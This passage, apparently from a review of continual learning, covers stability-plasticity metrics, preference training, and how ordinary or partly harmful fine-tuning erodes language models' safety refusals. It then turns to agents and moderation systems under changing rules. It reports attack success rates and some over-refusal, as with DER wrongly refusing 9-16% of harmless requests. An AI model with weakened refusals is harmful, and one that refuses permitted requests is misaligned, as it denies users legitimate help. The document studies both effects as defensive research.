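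*Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) uses related measures, but compares the learner with a model trained jointly on all the data rather than with the learner's own earlier performance. The stability gap is how far the learner falls short of the joint model on old data while it trains on new data. The plasticity gap is the shortfall on the new data, and the continual knowledge gap is the shortfall on everything seen so far. The continual knowledge gap therefore combines stability and plasticity in one score, weighted by how much old and new data the test set contains. Unlike a drop-area ratio, these measures also count any shortfall that existed before the change.

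The remaining kind of area is the area under a trade-off frontier. A tester trains the same method several times with different settings, such as the value of λ, and plots the stability and plasticity of each result. For every level of stability, the frontier shows the highest plasticity that the method reached with at least that much stability. ParetoCL covers a range of balances with a single network, so it could trace this frontier with less compute.

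The cautious and balanced learners could be the same method, A, with a strong and a weak penalty. The area under A's staircase-shaped frontier is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48. Suppose method B reaches (0.95, 0.2) with a strong penalty and (0.5, 0.8) with a weak one. Its area is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.49, so B scores slightly higher.

The two frontiers cross, however. Method A has higher plasticity than B (0.4 against 0.2) if a company needs a stability of at least 0.9, but lower plasticity (0.6 against 0.8) if 0.5 is enough. Counting only the area where stability is above 0.5 reverses the ranking and gives A twice B's score, 0.18 against 0.09. A company that would never accept stability below 0.5 should ignore the area below that level, where B gains most of its total.

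The score also depends on how the tester draws the curve. Joining the points with straight lines instead of steps raises the totals to 0.51 for A and 0.63 for B, but this relies on the untested assumption that intermediate settings would give intermediate results. With steps, each extra setting can enlarge the area but never reduce it, so a method tested with twenty settings has an advantage over one tested with two.

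### What a single number is good for

When one method is both more stable and more plastic than another, the means and the product all rank it higher. A combined score affects the ranking only when one method is more stable and the other is more plastic, and the ranking then depends on the weights.

This situation seems to be common. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash that update their own instructions or stored experience, under four kinds of drift. It split the aggregate scores into plasticity and stability and found that the two were negatively correlated. In every scenario, the most plastic method was less stable than the most conservative one. GEPA, which discovers rules and applies them broadly, had the highest average plasticity (+6.2). ReasoningBank, which retrieves a stored item only for a similar request, had a plasticity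 of +3.3 but the best average stability (−1.9, where 0 means no net loss). *PEFT-Arena*, a benchmark for methods that fine-tune only a small part of a model, also found a trade-off in every method it tested, though the pattern differed between methods, and concludes that neither measure is sufficient alone.

A single score is still useful for good reasons. An automatic search over settings needs a way to rank two results when one is more stable and the other more plastic. Anyone who chooses one system to deploy also makes this trade-off, whether or not they write down the weights. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them. The harmonic mean can also reveal a failure that the arithmetic mean obscures. A frozen learner with perfect retention and no adoption has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.

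The weights are easiest to defend when they come from actual costs. In the calendar example, the frozen learner wrongly shows 20 calendars and the over-applying learner wrongly refuses 10 requests. If a wrongly shown calendar costs the company five times as much as a wrong refusal, the frozen learner's errors cost as much as 100 wrong refusals, compared with 10 for the over-applying learner. The over-applying learner is the better choice unless a wrong refusal costs more than twice as much as a wrongly shown calendar. A manager can judge whether that is likely, but few people would have an opinion about the right value of β.

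Many scores contain weights that nobody chose deliberately. In De Lange and colleagues' worst-case accuracy, for example, plasticity counts for half the score after two tasks but only 5% after twenty.

Scaling can also act as a hidden weight. Suppose joint retraining reaches a plasticity of only 0.6, and a tester divides each learner's plasticity by that figure. The cautious learner's plasticity rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and the balanced learner's from 0.6 to 1. The balanced learner now has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.80 to 0.78, whereas the cautious learner had the higher mean before scaling. Their products remain tied because both learners' plasticity scores grow by the same factor. But if the tester instead corrects all four original scores for a 10% chance of guessing right, using (score − 0.1)/0.9, the balanced learner has the higher product, 0.31 to 0.30.

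Components with different ranges cause a similar problem. Lavoura and colleagues' three algorithms scored between 0.989 and 1.038 on stability and between 0.180 and 0.283 on plasticity. Ranking them by harmonic mean gives the same order as ranking them by plasticity, and the reverse of their order on stability. A reader who saw only the combined score would not know that stability had no effect on the ranking.

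The two scores at each setting are therefore more useful for choosing a method than any average of them. If a ranking is necessary, one option is to set a minimum for stability and compare plasticity among the methods that meet it. The minimum is also a value judgement, but people can discuss it in ordinary terms, such as "no more than two new errors per hundred unchanged requests".

### Combined scores after a norm change

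*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a drop in performance on an earlier problem is a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. A score that measures stability on the old labels does not make this distinction, as with the forgetting measure in the calendar example.

The table shows four scores for the learners in the calendar example. For CL-F1, the old norm is the first task and the new norm is the second, and each is tested on all 100 requests. For the Stability–Plasticity Ratio, each learner assigns 95% probability to the answer it chooses, and a random network assigns 50% to each answer.

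| Score | Frozen | Exact | Over-applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-F1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Stability–Plasticity Ratio | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.38 |
| Harmonic mean of the four-score stability and plasticity | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmonic mean of retention and adoption | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

CL-F1 ranks the frozen learner, which receives no update, above the exact learner, which is updated perfectly. The frozen learner loses little on CL-Plasticity because it already answers 80 of the 100 requests correctly under the new norm, while the exact learner loses 20 points of CL-Stability for making the changes the company wanted. *SWE-Bench-CL* proposes the score for sequences of coding tasks, so this result is a reason not to apply it to reversed norms, but it isn't a flaw in the score's original use.

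The Stability–Plasticity Ratio does even worse. The paper gives its range as 0 to 1, but the over-applying learner falls below 0 because a confident "wrong" answer has a higher loss than a guess. The companion plasticity ratio becomes unusable. On the updated labels, it is about 12 for the exact learner, but it would be about −108 if the norm had reversed 22 answers instead of 20. In that case, the old assistant would have started out slightly worse than a random network, making the denominator negative.

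The four-score design of Lavoura and colleagues ranks the learners correctly here, but only because the norm change was small. When a learner changes only the answers it should, its stability and plasticity add up to 1, so their harmonic mean is 2P(1 − P), where P is plasticity. This is highest when P is ½. If the company had reversed 80 of the 100 answers, a learner that made exactly those 80 changes would score 0.32, while one that made only 50 of them would score 0.50.

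The area under a stability-plasticity curve also depends partly on how many requests the norm change affected, which has nothing to do with the quality of the method. Suppose a tester plots the four-score stability and plasticity of a method at many settings. No method can go beyond the line from (1, 0), where it changes nothing, to (0.8, 0.2), where it makes all 20 changes and no mistakes. The largest possible area is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the norm had reversed 40 answers, the largest possible area would be 0.32.

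A drop-area ratio on the old labels would be no better. The exact learner's accuracy on them falls from 100% to 80% and should never recover, so its lost area grows for as long as the test continues, while the frozen learner loses no area.

An area score becomes meaningful again if stability covers only the unchanged cases and plasticity only the reversed ones. The exact learner then scores (1, 1), and the largest possible area is 1 regardless of how many answers the norm reversed. Suppose a method has 97.5% retention and 60% adoption at a cautious setting, and 87.5% retention and full adoption at a stronger one. The area under its staircase is 0.875 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.935, close to the maximum. But for a company that requires at least 95% retention, only the area between 95% and 100% retention matters, and there the method covers 0.015 out of a possible 0.05, or 30%.

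Performance over time can also be summarized in one score, the area under the accuracy curve, provided that each test uses the labels in force at the time. This area reflects how often the assistant was right while people were using it, even if the norm changed several times. The area lost on cases whose labels were reversed would show how long the assistant kept following an outdated norm.

The same correction applies to training, which has to combine its aims in a single loss. Chen and colleagues write the aim of continual alignment as

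L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref is the loss on current preferences, R anchors the model to its earlier aligned versions, and M is an optional term for consolidating or retrieving earlier preference data. If R covers every earlier answer, tuning λ to keep R low will select models that resist the new norm.

Old labels are still a fair test for requests that come with the previous edition of the handbook. A tester could score these requests as a third component, but should not count the same answer as correct when the request comes with the current edition.

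## Can a language model learn new preferences without losing its safety behaviour?

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests in the last stages of their training, and further training can weaken those refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have greatly reduced this effect, partly with the methods described above. However, their experiments mostly teach models new skills or preferences, and rarely require a model to change an answer that used to be correct.

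### How preference training sets a model's behaviour

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then usually train it in two more steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. If someone asks for help with a burglary, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one might be instructions.

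Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, compares the model with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was after SFT. For each pair it calculates a margin

r = β [ log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π_ref is the reference copy's probability, and β is a scaling constant. The margin starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The loss is −log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), so a larger margin means a lower loss. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the reference copy.

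Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when a model's positions on contested topics form during training. They tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o, another language model, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

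Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set the models' positions, often very early in training. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became hardly more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both datasets were created to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

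Preference optimisation on two standard datasets changed the positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which fits most of the figures. But with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27. They attribute the generally small shifts to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style but take the same position.

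### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Some of the earlier evidence comes from Llama 2. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained its 7-billion-weight base version on a safety task and a general task, in either order, with 2,261 examples of each. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when someone objects to an unsafe remark. Across nine pairings, learning the second task lowered the model's score on the first by an average of about 18 percentage points when the safety task came first and about 4 points when the general task did.

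Forgetting differed widely between tasks. Accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from about 98% to 55% after training on school science, while the third safety task never lost more than 5 points. Forgetting also varied between social groups. The model lost the most accuracy on toxic statements about Muslims, in one case 10 points more than it lost on average. Ung and colleagues found that the model forgot most on the tasks with the most sharply curved loss. This agrees with the ½dᵀFd approximation, although they measured curvature for only six tasks.

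*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two ideas about why refusals are fragile. The first is elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. The second is the safety basin, a region around the model's weights in which refusals hold. Refusals collapse abruptly at the edge of this region, so one large weight update in the wrong direction can do more harm than several small ones.

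One study tested whether some harmless examples damage safety behaviour more than others. It selected 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, by the size of the gradient each produced. It then measured how training on these examples affected the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
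|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. Many of these examples called for a very short answer where the safety-trained model would have written a longer one. The damage may therefore depend more on the format of the examples than on their subject.

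Bach and colleagues used this finding to design a filter. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradients of the rest, and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch. They then trained models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The filter lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Average task accuracy rose by about 2 points on Qwen and was almost unchanged on Llama.

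Limiting the size of every gradient helped much less, with an attack success rate of 31.2% on Qwen. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the size of the steps. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the rate was 17.4% on Qwen but 40.2% on Llama. The paper's text describes the Llama result as worse than ordinary training, but the table shows a slight improvement. The filter needs no safety data but adds 51% to the computation.

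After a norm change, the filter would probably remove the examples that matter most. Suppose the calendar assistant assigns 95% probability to showing a colleague's calendar. With the usual log loss, an example labelled "decline" produces a gradient at its output 19 times as large as one labelled "show" (0.95 against 0.05). If the assistant already handles most requests in the batch correctly, the median gradient will be small and the filter will discard the updated answers.

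### Established methods applied to refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their data. They treated safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second. For the safety task, they trained a base model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. The second task was school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python code. Methods with a replay buffer could store safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data.

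The table gives results for LLaMA2-7B when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. The attack success rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and a separate model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Attack success after code | Maths accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
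| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.1% |

MagMax merges the weights from the two stages, keeping the larger change to each weight. DER combines replay with distillation from the safe model. Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step before each update. It had the lowest attack success rates, but its accuracy on film reviews was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

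Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 77% to 87%. A-GEM's rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, while DER's stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%. When harmful examples made up 30% of the maths data, the rate was 4.8% for DER, 7.1% for Lisa (an existing defence) and 59.9% for LwF. LwF's scores for clean data and 10% harmful data are almost identical, which is surprising, so they deserve little weight.

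DER had the best overall balance, but in tests it wrongly refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1% to 3% for LwF. The over-applying learner in the calendar example made the same kind of mistake. Attack success rate alone would not reveal this problem, because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%.

The harmful examples contradict the model's earlier training, so this experiment resembles training on a reversed norm, except that the old answers are still right. At the 30% level, DER's 250 stored examples largely counteracted about 1,500 harmful ones. This is desirable when the new data are malicious, but DER would probably protect outdated answers in its buffer just as well.

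### When safety is the new material

Training a model to be safer can also make it worse at other things, an effect called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as forgetting, in which the model loses general abilities it learned earlier as it learns to be safe. The paper's method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), is a form of the gradient projection described earlier.

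OGPSA starts with two small sets of reference examples, typically 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. It computes the gradient of the loss on each set and converts the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces each safety gradient g with

g − U(Uᵀg)

which removes the part of g that lies along those directions. A-GEM makes such a correction only when the old and new gradients conflict, while OGPSA removes the overlap even when the safety update would have helped general ability. It recomputes the directions regularly, every 5 steps in the main DPO experiments.

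The table shows scores before and after safety training, which consisted of SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 examples. StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. Higher is better on all three.

| Model and training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
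| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

On Qwen, OGPSA kept nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, with almost no loss of safety. But the model scored 70.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.1 after ordinary safety training. On Llama, OGPSA did worse on safety than ordinary safety training. The model scored 5 points lower on StrongReject, and 45.8 instead of 59.4 on WildChat, another safety test.

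The method protected mainly the abilities that its reference examples covered. In tests with DPO alone on Qwen, helpfulness examples raised the SimpleQA score only from 1.6 to 1.9, while truthfulness examples raised it to 3.2. Directions computed only once, at the start, gave no protection on that test (a score of 1.5). After a norm change, the reference examples would therefore need to be checked for outdated answers, just as a replay buffer would.

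Unlike the experiments on preserving refusals, this one required the models to change some of their existing answers, since they had previously complied with many of the harmful requests. It shows that a model can change its behaviour on one group of requests without losing much elsewhere. However, the models mostly had to keep factual knowledge and general skill, rather than norms that closely resemble the changed ones.

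### Learning several preferences in sequence

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a longer series of six preference datasets, using supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation on each. The datasets covered, in order, following instructions, answering questions at the level of a human expert, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety again (Safe-RLHF) and truthfulness.

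The first of LifeAlign's two components, Focalized Preference Optimization, multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(r))². When the model has clearly learned a pair, with σ(r) at 0.9 for example, the factor is 0.01 and the pair has little further influence. By this formula, the factor is 0.25 when r is zero and approaches 1 only when the model firmly favours the rejected answer, although Li and colleagues state that it stays close to 1 for pairs the model has not learned. This component also uses replay, adding 20% of each task's examples to a fixed-size buffer and discarding the oldest when the buffer is full.

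The second component, Short-to-Long Memory Consolidation, edits the weight changes after each task. The trainer first breaks the update into independent components and discards the weakest, keeping 90% of its total strength (measured by squared size). The next step splits what remains into a part p that lies along earlier tasks' updates and a part o at right angles to them. The final update is

o + λp

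with λ set to 0.5. This keeps the new directions in full and halves the part that overlaps with earlier learning.

Li and colleagues compared LifeAlign with seven other methods. Among these, O-LoRA steers each new update away from earlier ones, L2P learns short additions to the input instead of changing the model, and CPPO is a version of PPO for continual learning. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers against reference answers. The table gives scores out of 100 after all six tasks.

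| Method | Average | Backward transfer | Harmlessness | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 34.04 | +3.26 | 42.69 | 26.18 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 39.72 | −9.21 | 50.23 | 43.05 |
| GEM | 45.15 | −10.47 | 50.39 | 46.41 |
| CPPO | 46.05 | −10.20 | 50.03 | 46.15 |
| EWC | 46.15 | −11.82 | 61.81 | 41.55 |
| O-LoRA | 48.66 | −18.28 | 50.28 | 49.28 |
| Experience replay | 49.11 | −6.66 | 47.88 | 46.98 |
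| LifeAlign | 57.42 | +1.31 | 54.38 | 64.74 |
| Separate model for each task | 54.84 | n/a | 45.78 | 52.90 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 57.01 | n/a | 50.19 | 60.09 |

LifeAlign had the highest average, slightly above joint training. (The average for ordinary sequential training looks too low, since its six task scores average 44.5.) Most of the gain came from consolidation. The average was 49.11 with neither Focalized Preference Optimization nor consolidation, 51.83 with Focalized Preference Optimization alone, and 55.63 with consolidation alone. LifeAlign also kept its lead when the tasks came in reverse or random order. But its advantage over replay was 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, and only 0.7 on Mistral-7B.

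The evidence on safety is more mixed than the average suggests. EWC ended with a much higher harmlessness score than LifeAlign. Even ordinary sequential training scored 50.23 on harmlessness, compared with 45.78 for a model trained on that task alone, so the later tasks may not have damaged harmlessness. LifeAlign's clearest success on safety was on Safe-RLHF, which was followed by only one more task.

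Li and colleagues present the method as a response to shifting social norms, but their six tasks only add preferences. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since helpfulness favours answering and harmlessness sometimes favours refusing, but no task reverses the preferred answer to an earlier request. Li and colleagues also score every earlier task against its original reference answers.

Both components could hinder a reversal. As in ordinary replay, an outdated pair in the buffer would counteract the updated one. With equal weight on each, the combined loss is lowest at r = 0, where the model favours neither answer more than the reference copy did. If the new update had to undo an earlier one exactly, it would lie entirely along that earlier update, and consolidation with a λ of 0.5 would leave half of the old change in place.

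### The closest test of a reversal

Bhatia and colleagues came closest to reversing a preference in their second set of experiments. They generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. They then used this data to train models that had already acquired positions during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

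The outcome depended on the training method. For Llama 3 3B on immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when supportive answers were preferred in the data. When opposing answers were preferred, which the model had rarely given after SFT, the model shifted towards opposition but did not adopt it as its main position. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, with changes in support of 0.00 and −0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. If a company used PPO with a strong penalty to replace a norm, its model might therefore still follow the old one.

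This experiment measures whether the model adopts new preferences, but not whether it keeps the old ones it should. Each version of the data appears to push the model in the same direction on all 11 topics, so there was no topic on which it should have kept its position. The experiments on refusals show that models of up to 8 billion parameters can keep most of their safety behaviour while learning mathematics, coding or further preferences, but they do not test whether the same models could give up one outdated norm.

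A direct test would be to teach a model several norms, reverse one, and score three groups of requests separately: those whose correct answer changed, similar ones whose correct answer did not, and harmful ones the model should still refuse. None of these studies does this. The second group is probably the most important to add, because DER's wrong refusals show that a model can keep refusing harmful requests but also refuse acceptable ones.

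## How do AI agents and moderation systems cope when their rules change?

A system can follow a new rule without retraining if the rule is stored outside its weights, for example in written instructions, a memory of past tasks or a library of decided cases. This avoids the weight changes that cause forgetting. But agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) and moderation systems (which judge whether online posts are acceptable) can still lose old behaviour, because new instructions can overwrite old ones and they can apply a rule to the wrong case.

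### Learning from a changed reward

Some early work on changing ethics put the norm in the reward a system learns from. Chaput and colleagues designed two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, for agents that share out energy in a simulated neighbourhood grid. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to prefer the actions that earned more.

Both algorithms use a Q-table, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. In standard Q-learning, the agent updates the estimate after each action:

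Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A table can hold only a limited number of entries, but energy use is continuous. Even in steps of 1 watt-hour, choosing how much to consume and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours, gives just over a million possible actions. The algorithms therefore use self-organising maps, which group similar situations and actions around a small number of typical ones. QDSOM uses a dynamic map, designed to keep adjusting as conditions change.

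Chaput and colleagues report that the algorithms adapted to changes in the reward and outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods. However, an agent that learns this way has to take a newly wrong action to find out that it is wrong. In an invented example, an action used to earn 1 and now earns 0, while the best alternative earns 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on later rewards, the agent has to take the wrong action seven times before that action's stored value drops below 0.5. Stored values don't change for situations the agent doesn't meet, so outdated behaviour persists along with behaviour that is still right.

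### Agents that edit their own instructions

Retraining a large language model after every task would cost too much, so many agents leave the weights frozen and edit the harness, meaning the prompt, memory, skill files and control code around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* compared three ways of doing this with the same underlying model:

- ReasoningBank turns each finished task into a short lesson and stores it. On a later task, it adds the most similar stored lesson to the prompt.
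- GEPA rewrites a strategy section that the agent reads on every task.
- Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the whole harness, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on a set of validation tasks.

Each method was run on four streams of tasks, each divided into blocks of 50 training tasks of the same kind. Nobody told the agent when a new block began or that it should preserve earlier skills, and its only feedback was whether it had succeeded at each task.

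In topic drift, the agent wrote queries for three databases in turn. In workflow drift, the tools stayed the same but the right way to use them changed. Requests in the first block lacked a detail that the agent had to ask for. In the second block, requests were complete and the scoring penalised needless questions. In domain drift, the agent moved from simulated science experiments to tool use and then to database queries. Compound drift combined these changes, with two databases followed by the two tool-use workflows.

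The study tested the agent on held-out tasks after each block. B(k) is its accuracy on task group k before any learning, and A(t, k) is its accuracy on that group after t training tasks. If the block for group k ends at τ(k), then

plasticity = average over k of [A(τ(k), k) − B(k)]

stability = −(average over k of [I(k) + F(k)])

F(k) is forgetting, the drop in accuracy from the end of group k's block to the end of the stream. I(k) is interference, the average drop below B(k) in tests before that block begins. Both count as zero if accuracy rises. Most measures of stability leave out interference, although learning a rule for one kind of task can lower accuracy on another kind that the agent has not yet practised.

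The table gives plasticity followed by stability, in percentage points. In workflow drift, for example, GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first workflow, then lost 13.0 of them while gaining 6.5 on the second. Its plasticity was therefore (15.5 + 6.5)/2 = 11.0 and its stability −13.0/2 = −6.5.

| Stream | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | +0.7 / −1.1 | +1.7 / −4.8 | −2.0 / −0.3 |
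| Workflow drift | +8.5 / −4.8 | +11.0 / −6.5 | +3.8 / −0.5 |
| Domain drift | +1.1 / −0.4 | +4.7 / −2.4 | +4.2 / −3.1 |
| Compound drift | +3.1 / −1.4 | +7.5 / −3.3 | +2.9 / −4.4 |
| Average | +3.3 / −1.9 | +6.2 / −4.3 | +2.2 / −2.1 |

Much of this pattern comes from how many tasks each edit affects. GEPA's strategy section goes into every prompt, so a useful rule can improve a whole group of tasks, but it also affects tasks it doesn't suit. After the two database blocks in compound drift, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore the data and test queries. Accuracy on the first tool-use workflow fell 6.8 points below its starting level before the agent had practised any of those tasks. According to the study, this happened because the prompt pushed the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user.

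Later edits can also erase earlier ones. When the tool-use tasks arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases into one, cutting them from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end of the stream, a 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. In domain drift, GEPA instead added new sections, kept the six on science experiments word for word, and showed no forgetting. The method does not ensure that GEPA will add sections rather than condense existing ones.

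Agents using ReasoningBank mostly retrieve lessons from tasks similar to the current one, which limits both the damage and the benefit a lesson can bring. In domain drift, once a group had its own lessons, the agent never retrieved another group's. Before that, it always retrieved an unrelated lesson, because ReasoningBank sets no minimum similarity for retrieval.

Meta-Harness can edit more than the other two, yet its average stability is close to ReasoningBank's, largely because its validation check rejected at least half the proposed edits in topic and workflow drift. Without the check, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in topic drift and from −0.5 to −5.5 in workflow drift.

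Plasticity and stability trade off less strictly than these explanations might suggest. Across the twelve pairs in the table, their correlation is about −0.72, but GEPA beat Meta-Harness on both measures under domain drift and compound drift. An agent that learns more can also lose more, and GEPA was the least stable method on average. It still finished with the largest gain over the original agent, 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness.

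Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The original agent's accuracy on the second tool-use workflow ranged from 77.1% to 79.2% across streams, although the agent had not changed. Since forgetting and interference count only losses, random variation alone would make stability negative.

### Similar requests that need opposite behaviour

Workflow drift comes closest to a reversed norm. When a request lacked a detail, the original agent usually acted anyway, asking for clarification only 4% to 6% of the time. With GEPA, practice on the first workflow raised this rate to 29.8%, and practice on the second cut it to 11.2%. In compound drift, Meta-Harness raised the rate to 60.8% with a rule against guessing. It then overwrote that rule with an instruction to act immediately, and the rate fell to 8.5%.

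However, no correct answer had changed. The rule "ask if a detail is missing, otherwise act" would have suited both workflows. GEPA and Meta-Harness replaced one general rule with its opposite and did not learn where each applied, much like the learner that over-applied its rule in the calendar example.

ReasoningBank kept both sets of lessons but could not reliably retrieve the right one. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a request's closest match scored about 0.84 on average whether it came from the same workflow or the other one, so no minimum similarity could have separated them. By the end, 52% of requests with a missing detail retrieved a lesson from the wrong workflow, and ReasoningBank's gain on those requests had shrunk from 12.5 points to 4.5. A calendar assistant could easily have the same problem, because requests for one's own calendar and for a colleague's differ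 by only a few words.

Mixing the tasks, which is similar to replay, did not solve the problem either. When the four groups in compound drift arrived in random order, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. ReasoningBank's fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

### A library of decided cases

If a system stores decided cases, people can change the verdicts when a norm changes. Chaput and colleagues describe a 2009 design by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee in which an agent compares each proposed action with similar past ones and looks for another action if the closest match was unethical. But they point out that if consuming 500 watt-hours was acceptable in one situation, it is not obvious whether 600 would be acceptable in a similar one.

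*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to posts on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. A model called NoteCap extracts each post's riskiest phrases, main claim, topic and style of expression. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar summaries have similar numbers. The system then finds the 16 most similar labelled cases in its library and gives the post the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, a human reviews the post. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing either model.

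To test CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 50,000 posts. Moderators had sorted the posts into four risk levels by how much each one stirred up hostility between men and women. The team used 5,000 posts for testing, another 5,000 to set the similarity thresholds, and the remaining 40,000 as the source of the library's cases. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person that do not generalise to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20% of the total, though the posts themselves stayed the same.

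The table shows results before and after the change, averaged over the four levels. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of posts needing a label that get it. Class-RAG is an existing method that adds similar past cases to a fine-tuned classifier's input. The fixed-examples method also retrieves past cases, but Lu and colleagues deliberately left the labels on those cases out of date.

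| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fixed examples | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

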